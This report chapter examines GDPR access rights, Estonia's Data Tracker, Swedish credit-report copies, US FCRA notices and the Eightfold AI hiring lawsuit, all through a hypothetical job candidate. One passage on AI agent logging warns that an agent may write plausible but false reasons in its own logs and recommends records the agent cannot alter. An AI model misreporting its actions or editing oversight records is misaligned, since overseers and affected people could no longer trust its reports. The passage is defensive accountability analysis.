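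A developer can search stored training texts for a name, but a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain no entry on Pell to copy out. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so access rights apply only to their inputs and outputs. The EDPB was more cautious in an opinion that December, which said that whether a model is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. Even on the EDPB's view, Pell could not learn anything from a copy of the weights.

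People can't rely on asking the chatbot about themselves, because it may invent the answer. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) describes a complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI told him it could not correct the data. According to noyb, the company also disclosed nothing about the data it processed, their sources or their recipients.

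European governments seem ready to accept that some data will stay in models. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June 2026 draft of the planned data law reform, covers sensitive data, such as health information, that end up in a model incidentally. A developer that can't remove these data without disproportionate effort would at least have to keep them out of the model's outputs. This would protect people from disclosure without notifying them.

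### Knowing whom to ask

The main limit of the right of access is that a person must already suspect that a particular organisation holds data on her. Pell can name one company because its agent wrote to her. Candidates the agent profiled but never contacted have no reason to write to anyone. No public register shows who has profiled whom, and each request reaches only one controller.

Pell could have her own agent send requests to 500 employers. Most would truthfully reply that they hold nothing about her, but all 500 would then have her name and address, and some would want a copy of her passport. The right is much more useful to someone who has a clue about whom to ask, such as an odd email or an unexplained rejection.

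### Requests that go unanswered

People who know whom to ask may still get an incomplete answer or none. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) analyses 121 access requests made since 2018 in connection with the group's cases, with at most two complaints per company. Only 16.5% of the requests received a satisfactory reply, while 53.7% received an incomplete one and almost 30% received none.

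These figures probably overstate how often companies fail, because they come only from cases that noyb took up, many of which involve large technology companies. But noyb points out that its complainants had lawyers and could send repeated reminders, which most people wouldn't do.

Regulators can order a company to answer, but this can take years. In January 2019 noyb filed eight complaints against streaming services, and noyb (2025) reports that the Austrian authority ordered YouTube to comply in August 2025. YouTube had withheld information about purposes, storage periods, recipients and tracking cookies. In July 2025 noyb filed three more access complaints, against TikTok, AliExpress and WeChat. The WeChat complaint is with the Dutch authority, and noyb still lists it as pending; the latest entry is from June 2026. People who want to contest a hiring score can't wait that long, because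 the job will have gone to someone else.

### Requests from impostors

Companies also have good reason to be careful about answering, because the person asking may be impersonating someone else. *GDPArrrrr* (2019) describes how James Pavur, then a doctoral student at Oxford, tested this with the consent of his fiancée and co-author, Casey Knerr. He wrote to 150 organisations in her name, using an email address that looked like hers. He began with little more than her name, email addresses and phone numbers. After 75 requests, he used what he had learned to make the other 75 more convincing.

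Of the 83 organisations that held data about her, 24% sent it to him without any real check on who was asking. Another 16% asked for weak identification that he could easily have forged, though he did not try, and 39% asked for something stronger. About 13% ignored him, and 5% said they had no data although she had an account. The remaining 3% misread the request and deleted her data, so an impostor could also get a person's records deleted by accident. The replies included her Social Security number, part of a credit card number, and old passwords, some of which still worked elsewhere.

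Pavur tested this with one person's data, and the exact percentages matter less than how little he needed to start. An AI agent could now run the same attack against thousands of people, and image generators make it easier to fake a plausible picture of an identity card.

Guidance has since improved. In its guidelines on access, finalised in 2023, the EDPB tells companies to verify people through an existing login where possible and to avoid copies of identity documents unless they are necessary and suitable. Companies' practices have improved less than the guidance. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR "Right Of Access" Policies* (Di Martino et al., 2022) retested 40 organisations two years after an earlier study had exposed weaknesses. Of the organisations that had been vulnerable, 53% had not fixed their procedures, and 27% of the others had potentially become weaker.

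The company can't verify non-users by login, because they have none. It could send Pell's file to the address its agent used to contact her, so an impostor writing from another account wouldn't receive it. For people it never contacted, the company may have only the profile to check a request against, and much of that profile is public.

This tempts companies to ask for more. The GDPR allows them to request further information only if they have reasonable doubts about someone's identity. In 2020 Clearview AI, whose software matches faces against photos scraped from the web, asked people who wanted their file for a photo and a government-issued ID. Clearview needed a photo to search for a face, but this meant that people had to give a face recognition company another good photo of themselves to find out what it already had. Demands like this also deter honest people, who may reasonably decide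 not to send a copy of their passport just to get an answer.

### When is a request abusive?

Companies also complain about people who ask for their own data for the wrong reasons. The Court of Justice had been generous to such people. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient wanted a copy of his dental records to prepare a claim against his dentist. The Court held that he could have a first copy free of charge without giving reasons, even if his aim had nothing to do with data protection. In January 2025 it ruled that an authority cannot treat complaints as excessive merely because one person has filed many. The authority has to show that the person had an abusive intention.

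The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) concerns a man living in Austria who signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and sent an access request 13 days later. The company refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000. In March 2026 the Court held that even a first request can be excessive if the controller proves that the person made it to set up a compensation claim rather than to learn about the processing. A public record of many requests followed by claims can count as evidence. To receive compensation, the person must also prove actual damage, and his own conduct must not have been its main cause.

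MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* argues that the judgment must be read together with the two earlier ones. Read that way, it does not restrict Pell's right of access. The Court considered whether the man had volunteered his data, why he did so and how soon afterwards he asked for access, whereas Pell did not give the company any data for its file. Even if she sent 500 requests, their number alone would not make them abusive.

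The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would go further by letting a controller refuse or charge for an access request if the person abuses her rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also says that people should be as specific as possible and that very broad requests are excessive. This is a poor fit for non-users, who ask broad questions because they don't know what the company has.

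The case for limiting access requests is that they are free to make but take up company staff time, which gives serial claimants and people in unrelated disputes some leverage. A commentary on Mondaq suggests that a limit may have only a modest effect, since companies would still have to show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. But it notes that the Commission would accept proof of abuse to a "reasonable level", which is less than companies have needed so far.

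Opponents think the change would affect far more people than serial claimants. In an example from noyb, an employee requests a record of her working hours for a dispute over unpaid work, and her employer calls the request abusive. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that controllers could refuse, delay or charge for requests by calling them abusive. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that, according to a European Trade Union Institute study, the reform would weaken workers' data rights, and notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights.

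Neither side has good figures on how common abuse is. noyb's finding that companies answer badly does not show that abuse is rare. Its survey of data protection officers is more relevant, because over 70% said that people's data rights do not create a significant workload. The Commission has little evidence to the contrary, because it proposed the change without a full impact assessment.

The EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted to tie it to abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Abusive intention is a better test than the Commission's, because Pell could want her file both to correct it and to challenge her rejection, and only the first purpose is clearly about protecting her data.

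The governments' June draft adopted this approach, allowing the controller to refuse if it can demonstrate an abusive intention. The standard of proof was still in dispute that month. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the Council presidency, some governments wanted "reasonable grounds to believe" to be enough. The presidency objected that this would affect people's rights, depart from the Court's case law and lead to more disputes. The draft's examples of abuse include requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", a vague phrase that a company might try to use against someone suing it.

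The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed their position on the whole package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament's position in February 2027. Until a new law takes effect, companies have to follow the current text and the Court's interpretation of it in Brillen Rottler.

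## Do logs that people can inspect prevent misuse?

An access request works only if a person can guess who holds data about her, and then she has to wait for the reply. A subject-visible log, a record she can inspect of who used her data or acted on it, could remove both problems. Estonia's Data Tracker (Andmejälgija), running since 2017, goes further than the access logs that the HEW committee proposed in 1973. It gathers such records from government databases and lets people inspect them at any time.

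The tracker is a good place to look for evidence that people behave better when the person they look up can see that they did so. It would not help Joan Pell, though, because it doesn't cover a private company's hiring software.

### What the Data Tracker shows

Estonians can open the tracker through the state portal, eesti.ee, or its app. Pope (2020), in *Trust and accountability patterns in digital government*, describes a plain list showing the organisation that used the data, the date and a reason. Such a list does not name the official who looked or show what the agency did with the data next. Estonia's separate health portal gives more detail. According to *A reference architecture for personal health data spaces*, it shows patients which medical professional requested their data, when, and which document that person viewed.

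When someone opens the tracker, it sends their personal identity code to the connected databases, which search their own logs and return the matching entries. The tracker keeps no central log. The databases exchange data through X-Road, a shared government system that already requires them to log queries. But each database owner has to build its own connection to the tracker, according to *Data tracker*, a page by the Information System Authority, which runs the service.

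Someone who finds a puzzling entry has to email the agency concerned, because there is no central office to ask. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can go to the Data Protection Inspectorate. Sander Randorg, who was in charge of the tracker in 2020, told Pope that people cared about the reason for a lookup, but that the entries described the data set more than why someone had wanted it. India's log of how people's digital identities have been used is even harder to read, because it reports errors as numbers, such as 800 for invalid biometric data.

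In 2020 the tracker had about 30,000 visits a month. Even if a different person made each visit, that would be only about 2% of Estonia's 1.3 million people. Some visitors came because agencies had sent them there instead of answering their questions by hand. More recent figures cover the whole portal, which 700,000 people visited 7.4 million times in 2025, according to the Information System Authority's *State Portal eesti.ee*. Private users visited the prescriptions service most, and the tracker was not in their top three.

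### Making it compulsory

The tracker at first covered four government agencies, according to e-Estonia. Joining was voluntary, and *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports that only 22 of more than 300 state databases had joined by November 2026. An empty list could therefore mean either that nobody had looked at a person's data or that someone had looked at it in a database the tracker didn't cover.

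ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reports that Estonian government agencies submitted tens of thousands of banking inquiries between January 2024 and February 2025, after a new enforcement register opened. The agencies had access to full transaction histories. People had a legal right to know about these queries but no easy way to see them. A bill before the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, would require users of the register to connect to the tracker first.

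In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs started work on making the tracker compulsory in general. The government approved a bill to do this on 26 November 2026, but parliament has yet to vote on it. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the bill would extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service.

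According to the ministry's explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026), the agency that makes a query would have to supply the log entry, because it knows what the query was for. If the data go to a private company, the entry would come from the state database that released them. Unless the database's own rules set a shorter period, people could see each entry for three years, the same period they have for claiming damages from the state.

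The exemptions would cover databases outside X-Road, including those that hold state secrets; databases that don't contain Estonian identity codes; and databases set up only to carry out an international agreement. Those running a database under one of the last two exemptions would have to tell the Information System Authority which one they rely on and why.

For police work and other sensitive purposes, the bill relies on delayed notice, which means withholding a notice until it can no longer defeat a legitimate purpose. An agency could withhold an entry where another law already lets it keep the person uninformed, but would have to show her the entry once that reason no longer applied. Sepp and colleagues reject a general exemption for databases with hidden entries, because almost any database may contain some. This is a sensible way to open police databases to inspection, but the body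 that restricts the person's rights also decides when to reveal the entry. The duty to report exemptions doesn't cover single entries, and a person can't complain about a missing entry if she doesn't know it is missing.

Minister Liisa Pakosta said people would receive a notification after the proceedings ended. The memorandum describes an entry in the tracker, which is less useful if nobody tells the person to look there.

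The bill also concerns queries between databases. A clerk who opens a neighbour's file in her own agency's system may not make such a query, so the tracker could miss some of the most ordinary snooping. In its letter *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025), the finance ministry's IT centre, RmIT, supports the aim of the reform but asks for the tracker to cover agencies' own officials as well as X-Road queries.

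### What it has exposed

Pakosta has said that the tracker helped to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. In the best-documented case, described in ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale*, people found entries they could not explain, such as lookups by doctors they had not visited for some time. Many institutions' information systems were automatically making broader queries than the law allowed. A person who passed on data in this way would face a fine of €1,200, and a company or institution would face one of €32,000.

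Officials also value the tracker for deterring misuse. Maarja Kirss of the Data Protection Inspectorate gives the example of a doctor who looks up a neighbour. According to Plantera, in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, fines in such cases are typically no more than €100, and what matters is that staff know about the log. Luukas Ilves, a former Estonian digital policy official, told Pope that such measures work "even if only 0.01% of people actively avail themselves of them". He also pointed to auditing. News stories about offenders help spread the message, including one about a medical worker who had helped a police officer check up on a spouse.

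These are the opinions of people close to the system, and the number of offenders caught cannot show whether they are right. The Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate's *Estonian data watchdog worried about misuse of population register* (2013) reports 34 proceedings over illegal use of that register in 2012, five years before the tracker, with fines of €20 to €400. So inspectors could already catch some snoopers without a public log. A fall in the number caught after 2017 might mean that the tracker deterred people or that inspectors looked less hard, while a rise might mean only that the tracker exposed more of the existing misuse.

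### Logs for patients

Patients in Denmark can use the national health portal, sundhed.dk, to see who has opened their records. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system also sent patients a letter when a doctor who had no treatment relationship with them opened their record. Denmark also audited the logs twice a year. Estonia and Australia, the other two countries the paper compared, expected patients to report suspicious behaviour themselves.

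The letter is sent to patients directly, so it reaches those who never open the log, and it doesn't bother them about ordinary visits. But it depends on the system having an accurate record of who is treating whom. A doctor covering for a colleague could set off a false alarm, and a doctor who is treating the patient could look up irrelevant information without triggering a letter.

Sweden relies more on patients who ask. Its patient data law entitles them to request information from a care provider about electronic access to their records, and providers must also check their logs regularly. *Evolving Perspectives on Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records in Sweden* reports that the national service for reading records online had 1.8 million users in January 2025. But patients who log in to see a test result have no particular reason to ask who else has seen it.

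In 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed giving patients a right to an access report, which would list everyone who had opened their electronic record over the previous three years. The department assumed that hospitals could produce the reports from security logs they already had to keep. Hospitals and insurers objected that these logs were scattered across many systems and hard to combine. They added that a single hospital stay could produce a list of hundreds of names, that few patients asked for the more limited lists already available, and that naming staff could put them at risk. The department never adopted the rule and said in 2018 that it intended to withdraw it.

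Estonia had an easier start because X-Road gave its databases a common way to exchange data. Even there, Randorg thought redesigning hundreds of services to support such a log was much harder than changing the underlying technology. A shared system also would not have solved the problem of the long list, which the Danish letter solves by picking out the one name that looks wrong.

### What happened when a hospital warned its staff

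*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes an experiment on 444 employees of a large American academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system caught each of them opening the record of a patient they were not treating. The same night, 219 of them got an email saying that the hospital had identified the access and that it violated privacy. The other 225 got no email. The patients played no part in the experiment.

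During those seven months, 4 of the 219 warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 others (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the email worked without immediate punishment, though staff may well have expected it.

The effect is too large to be due to chance, but the paper has some oddities. Its title page calls the trial nonrandomized, while the text describes a random selection of employees. The statistics section mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to come from a different paper. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for detecting this kind of access, so he had a commercial interest in the result.

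More importantly for subject-visible logs, the email went to the employee who looked, not to the patient, and the employee knew that software had already detected the access. The trial therefore shows that people stop when they learn they have been caught, but not that they would stop because a patient might one day open a log. Everyone in the trial had already snooped once, so it also can't show whether a log would have prevented the first offence.

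### The arithmetic of being noticed

If detection depends on the people a snooper looks up, he is more likely to be noticed when he looks up many people than when he looks up one. Suppose 5% of people check their logs and recognise misuse when they see it, so each person fails to notice with probability 0.95. If he looks up *n* people, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 99% for 100 people and 5% for one person.

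The same formula can test Ilves's remark. The bottom row of this table generously assumes that everyone in his 0.01% would recognise misuse.

| Share who check and recognise misuse | 1 person looked up | 10 people | 100 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

At 0.01%, even someone who looks up 100 people would probably not be caught. Ilves may still be right that the measures work, but if so, most of the deterrence must come from audits or an exaggerated fear of the log.

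The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to notice, independently of one another. It also assumes that every lookup leaves an entry and that people check before the entry disappears. A snooper can break the first assumption by choosing people who are unlikely to look. In Estonia, that includes anyone without the electronic identity needed to log in. The entry must also be detailed enough to arouse suspicion. If Pell's former husband works at a hospital where she is a patient, the entry would alarm her only if it named him rather than just the hospital.

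The hospital trial suggests that the kind of misuse a log is least likely to prevent is also the most common. Unwarned employees committed 326 further violations, and 313 of these involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. These employees were mostly interested in one particular person, and the formula gives them a low risk of being caught. It may understate that risk somewhat, because someone with a jealous colleague or a hostile relative has more reason than most to check her log, and repeated entries are easier to spot.

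Push notice would help most with these cases. If every suspicious lookup triggered a letter, and 60% of recipients read it and recognised the problem, the risk of being caught after looking up one person would rise from 5% to 60%. *State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, describes a mobile app that would tell Estonians whenever a new entry appeared in their access logs. The app would be simpler than the Danish system because it wouldn't have to decide which lookups are suspicious, but people might soon ignore it if most alerts concerned routine work.

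### Logs of what AI agents do

AI agents already produce detailed logs because developers need them to find faults. It is much less clear whether the people an agent affects can use them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents and similar systems and recorded whether a reader could clearly see particular functions in each. Of these documents, 46 were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation and governance frameworks.

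Forty documents clearly described the tools an agent used, 37 clearly described some record of its activity, and 30 clearly described effects on third parties. Only one described a clear way to challenge an action and get it reviewed, and that was a general paper on designing AI systems that people can contest rather than a description of an agent. Another 28 described a partial route, such as a feedback form with no stated procedure for handling responses.

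The audit has limits. One person did the main coding, the authors chose documents rich in technical detail, and a company may have a complaints procedure that those documents don't describe. A research paper on how well an agent books flights has little reason to discuss complaints from other passengers, but manuals and governance frameworks do, and the 17 documents that weren't research papers supplied only that one example. So the gap is probably real, although 1 in 63 is not an estimate of how many working agents have a complaints route.

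Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages, from the permission behind it to the chance to challenge it. Applied to the folder of profiles that the recruiter's agent sent to a supplier by mistake, the stages would look like this:

| Stage | What someone should be able to find out | In Pell's case |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and how far that went | The recruiter allowed a message to the supplier, but probably not the profiles |
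| Action | Which step had the consequence | The agent sent the attachment |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect | The recruiter's instruction, the message and the list of files |
| Checkpoint | Where someone could still have stopped it | Just before the message left the company |
| Validation | What checked the action, using evidence of its own | A separate program that looks for personal data in attachments |
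| Recovery | What someone can repair | The supplier can delete the folder, but not what its staff remember |
| Contestation | How the affected person can identify the action and get a review | Pell has a reference number and the address of someone who must answer |

A company can have most of these and still fail Pell. Without a reference number, she can't say which action she is complaining about, even if the company's trace is perfect. If the company reviews messages only after sending them, it can't stop her profile from getting out. An agent that checks its own work may also repeat its mistake, so Shi and DiFranzo want validation to use different evidence.

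They would give each group its own view of one underlying record. Developers would see the agent's detailed steps and errors. Auditors would see permissions and the versions of the policies and models in use. The recruiter would see the important steps and what he could still change. Pell would see only the action that involved her, the claimed reason for it, the responsible company and a way to get it put right. They do not want her to see the whole trace because it would contain other candidates' profiles and perhaps the recruiter's private messages. Keeping everything forever would also create a new store of sensitive data.

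All the views would carry the same action identifier, so a regulator could compare Pell's version with the full record and check whether the company had given her and its auditor different accounts. Separate views also partly answer the American hospitals' objection about long lists, since a patient's view need not include everything in the security log.

### Whom does a log deter when the actor is software?

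A nurse may decide not to open a patient's record if she expects the patient to see her name in the log. An AI agent has no job or reputation to lose, and a developer could train it to avoid certain lookups whether or not anyone inspects the log. The log could therefore deter only the people behind the agent: the user who gives the instruction, the deployer who decides what the agent may open, and the developer who builds it.

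Logs that people can inspect are likely to expose faults by deployers and developers, because software tends to repeat a fault across thousands of people and somebody is likely to notice even if very few check. In Estonia, the tracker exposed a badly designed automatic query, which the institutions could then correct for everyone. This didn't depend on officials feeling watched. A logistics company that knew all 2,000 candidates could see what its agent had read would have good reason to check the agent's settings beforehand.

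A log does much less to deter a user with one target. If Pell's former husband asks his employer's agent to look her up, the entry may show only that the company's software opened her file for "customer service". Because the agent opens the file for him, he may feel safer than a nurse who types in the name herself. To deter him, the company would have to be able to trace the entry to his instruction. An agent identifier, a label that lets others find out who is responsible for an agent's actions, could help. Pell might still not learn that it was him, since the Court of Justice held in Pankki S that people normally have no right to know which employee looked at their data. But the company could identify him when she complained.

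If the agent writes the reason given in a log entry, that reason may be plausible but have little to do with the user's request. The software around the agent should record the instruction and the files the agent opened, and keep that record where the agent can't change it.

Few people will read their logs every week, but Pell could have her own agent read hers and ask her only about entries that don't match her calendar or correspondence. This could raise the 5% considerably, even for someone whom only one person has looked up. To spot mismatches, the agent would need to see much of her private life. It would also need a log to read, and no law currently requires the logistics company to let her inspect one.

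## What happens when a credit check alerts the person checked?

Under section 11 of Sweden's Credit Information Act, a credit bureau that releases a report on someone must send that person a free written notice at the same time, so people don't have to look at a log to find out who has checked their credit. Credit bureaus collect data on people's finances and sell reports to lenders, landlords and other businesses. Most people in their files never chose to deal with the bureaus, so the rule is a working example of push notice to people in roughly Joan Pell's position.

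### The Swedish copy

The current wording of section 11, in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kreditupplysningslagen (1973:1173)* (2022), lists what the notice must contain:

- the name of the bureau, and contact details for its data protection officer if it must have one
- the purposes of the processing and its legal basis
- the categories of data, their sources, and how long the bureau will keep them
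- the data, ratings and advice that the report contains about the person
- the person's right to see and correct the data
- the categories of recipients, and who asked for this report
- the right to complain to the regulator, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY)

Much of this matches an Article 14 notice under the GDPR, but that notice gives only the categories of data. The Swedish notice must include the data themselves, any rating, and the name of whoever requested the check. If the logistics company had ordered a credit report on Pell, and the bureau had confused her with the other Joan Pell, she would have received a written notice listing the bankruptcy at about the time the recruiter learned of it, and she would have known which company to call.

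Swedes get this notice, usually known as the credit report copy, on paper or electronically. In a sample notice, UC, one of the main bureaus, invites people who get it by post to switch to a digital mailbox such as Kivra, which they open with their electronic identity. Kivra also sends text messages for four bureaus so that people can quickly learn of a check and verify the data.

One of the four is Dun & Bradstreet, formerly Bisnode. In Poland, Bisnode argued that writing once to 6.7 million people would cost almost a year's revenue. The Polish duty applied to everyone in the database, including people nobody would ever request a report on. In Sweden, a company from the same group has to notify people each time it releases a report on them. This duty is easier to pay for because it arises only then, and the price of the report can cover the notice.

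The law relaxes the notice rules in one case because of the volume of reports. When a bank orders reports only to calculate how much capital it must hold against its loans, the notice may come later, though without undue delay, and may leave out the data unless the person asks for them. It must still name the bank. A shorter notice seems reasonable here, since the bank isn't deciding anything about the borrower.

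A notice that names whoever requested the credit check is more useful if the law limits who may request one. IMY's *Credit information* explains that a bureau may release a report on a private individual only to someone with a legitimate need for it. A user guide from Creditsafe, another bureau, gives examples: a bank making a loan, a company selling on invoice, a landlord, or an employer filling a senior post with financial responsibility, such as finance director. A payroll manager might or might not qualify, so Pell could have disputed the check itself as well as the bankruptcy.

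She would take that dispute to the bureau. According to IMY's *What should I do if a credit reference agency has taken*, the bureau must make sure that the need is legitimate and investigate complaints. Bureaus need a licence from IMY, and the person responsible for a bureau that breaks the rules can face fines or prison.

### A gap in the rule

Until 2011, people in Sweden could use certain websites to check someone's credit without that person being notified. Sweden's constitutional law on freedom of expression protects some online databases much as it protects newspapers, and credit reports from those databases were exempt from the notice requirement. In November 2006, a site called Ratsit began offering income details to anyone who typed in a name. The Local's *New site makes checking friends' income easy* (2006) reports that searchers stayed anonymous and that the site didn't notify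 the people they looked up. Soon after the launch, 1,000 searches a minute overloaded the site's server.

Ratsit had about 610,000 registered users in a country of nine million when Nordstrom wrote about it for the Associated Press. Many Swedes were proud of their country's openness but thought this went too far, and they pressed the providers to limit anonymous searching. But in 2009 the head of the data protection authority complained that some companies were openly advertising a look at a neighbour's earnings for five kronor, with a promise that nobody would find out.

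The Swedish government's bill *Ett starkare skydd för den enskildes integritet vid kreditupplysning* (2010) extended two requirements to these databases: the person checked must get a copy of the report, and whoever requests it must have a legitimate need. It also required the databases' operators to send corrections to everyone who had received a wrong entry in the previous twelve months. This would matter to Pell, because correcting the bureau's file does little good if the recruiter keeps the old report.

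Some sellers then switched to supplying credit reports on USB sticks, which the 2011 rules for databases didn't cover, according to a later government memorandum, Regeringen's *Ett teknikoberoende skydd för den enskildes integritet vid kreditupplysning*. In 2012 the regulator, then Datainspektionen, asked the government to bring such services under the same requirements. The wording in force since 2022 still names only databases as an exception to the constitutional exemption. If a duty to notify depends on how the data are delivered, sellers have a reason to deliver them another way, and an AI agent can deliver a profile in any format its user likes.

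### What do the notices achieve?

There seem to be no published figures for how many frauds credit-check notices have stopped, how many errors people have corrected because of them, or what they cost the bureaus. Complaint statistics such as those in IMY (2022) could give some idea of how often people object to unjustified checks, but would not include most of the fraud, because someone who stops a false loan application by phoning the bank has no reason to write to a regulator.

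A notice could stop fraud. If an impostor applies for a loan in Pell's name, the bank orders a report and the bureau notifies her the same day, perhaps before the bank pays out. She knows she didn't apply, and she can see from the notice which bank to call. But most people who get a notice have just applied for something themselves, so they learn little from it. The Danish health portal avoids this by writing to patients only about suspicious lookups. A credit bureau can't easily do the same, because it doesn't know whether the application was genuine.

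The rush to Ratsit suggests that people look each other up more freely when nobody will find out. It is weak evidence, though, because the service was also new, easy to use and in the newspapers. The 2011 reform would have allowed a better test if the websites had published how many searches they handled before and after they had to send copies. The fall would have roughly shown how much snooping had depended on secrecy, although the new requirement of a legitimate need would have accounted for part of it.

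### Background checks and the Norwegian copy letter

Section 11 applies to credit reports, but an employer can learn a lot about someone without ordering one. In June 2024 IMY asked the Swedish government to investigate whether background checks need more regulation, according to DataGuidance's *Sweden*. It wanted the inquiry to cover companies that do checks for others and access to sources such as the tax register. The profile of Pell resembles a background check much more than a credit report. It includes her bankruptcy, which is the kind of fact a credit report contains, but because the agent found it on the web, no bureau would have sent her a copy.

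Norway has a similar rule, under which a person gets a *gjenpartsbrev*, or copy letter, when a bureau releases credit information about them. The country's new Credit Information Act has applied since 1 July 2022, according to Wikborg Rein's *Credit Information Act*. The text parliament adopted, Stortinget's *Vedtak til lov om behandling av opplysninger i kredittopplysningsvirksomhet (kredittopplysningsloven)* (2019), excludes messages to the person concerned from its definition of credit reporting. Otherwise, a copy letter might itself count as a release of credit information.

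Norway also requires debt information companies to send a notice or copy letter, according to the accounting journal Revisjon og Regnskap. Banks must report loans, credit limits and card balances to these companies, which let lenders see how much someone already owes. Lawmakers could extend the duty to them because they had created a new type of company with a defined task.

### The American design

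The United States regulates credit bureaus through the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. The act lets people ask to see a list of checks and requires notices at particular moments, but not for every check.

Anyone can ask a credit bureau for a list of who has obtained a report on them. The list covers the past two years for reports obtained for employment and the past year for most other purposes. The bureau provides it only on request, so it helps only people who think to ask.

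A lender or insurer that turns someone down, or offers worse terms, partly because of a credit report must tell them so in an **adverse action notice**. The notice must name the bureau, explain that the bureau didn't make the decision, and tell the person that they can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute errors.

**Notices in hiring.** An employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it may order a report, and must get written permission. If it plans to reject the applicant even partly because of the report, it must first provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights. The Act doesn't specify how long the employer must then wait before rejecting the applicant.

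An investigative report relies on interviews with neighbours, friends or colleagues about a person's character and way of life. Whoever orders one must notify the person in writing within three days of first requesting it. An agent that reads Pell's old forum posts gathers similar material, but it doesn't interview anyone, so this rule wouldn't apply. The rule might apply if an outside company's agent emailed her former colleagues to ask what she was like.

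The hiring rules would serve Pell better than the Swedish copy in one respect, because she would see the bankruptcy while the employer could still change its mind. The Swedish copy goes out when the recruiter gets the report, and the recruiter does not have to wait for her reply.

### Every check, or only bad outcomes?

The two designs miss different errors:

| What goes wrong | Notice of every check, as in Sweden | Notice of bad outcomes, as in the US |
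|---|---|---|
| An impostor gets a loan in Pell's name | She learns which bank asked | Nothing, because the bank said yes |
| An acquaintance misuses his job to order a report on her | She sees who asked | Nothing, unless she requests the inquiry list |
| A lender refuses her because of the other woman's bankruptcy | She sees the bankruptcy, but not that it caused the refusal | She learns that the report counted against her and can get a copy |
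| An employer dislikes her report but says another candidate was better | She sees the report and who ordered it | She gave permission for the check, but hears no more about it |
| An employer rejects her over web pages it found itself | Nothing | Nothing |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 loan applications, five come from impostors, and lenders approve four of those five and refuse 95 genuine applicants. The Swedish rule produces 1,000 notices, five of which come as a surprise. The American rule produces at most 96 notices. Nearly all of them matter to the people who get them, but only one concerns a fraud, and it may well go to the address the impostor gave.

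The designs also differ in who must send the notice. In Sweden the bureau sends it, and the bureau has no stake in whether Pell gets the job. In the United States the lender or employer usually has to send it, which means admitting that the report affected its decision. An employer that wants to avoid an argument can tell itself that the report made no difference, and Pell can't easily prove otherwise.

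Neither design covers a company that does its own research. That gap was small when research meant phone calls and courthouse visits, but it is much larger now that an AI agent can profile 2,000 people in an afternoon.

### Is an AI-made profile a consumer report?

Two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, want a court to close part of this gap. On 20 January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to large employers. Kistler has worked in product and project management for about 19 years. In December 2025 she applied for two senior jobs at PayPal through a web page with an Eightfold address, and she didn't get an interview for either.

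*Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik) alleges that Eightfold combines what applicants submit with data from employers and from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. The software then predicts how well each applicant fits the job, gives each a "match score" from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and ranks them. According to the complaint, employers typically review only applicants with high scores, and many applicants don't know that Eightfold exists.

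Kistler and Bhaumik's legal argument depends on two definitions in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A consumer report is any communication by a consumer reporting agency about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that is used to help decide whether they get credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for money, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply such reports to others. Neither definition requires any data about debts. If both definitions apply to Eightfold, applicants should have received a separate disclosure, given permission, and seen a copy of the report before any rejection. Kistler and Bhaumik say none of this happened.

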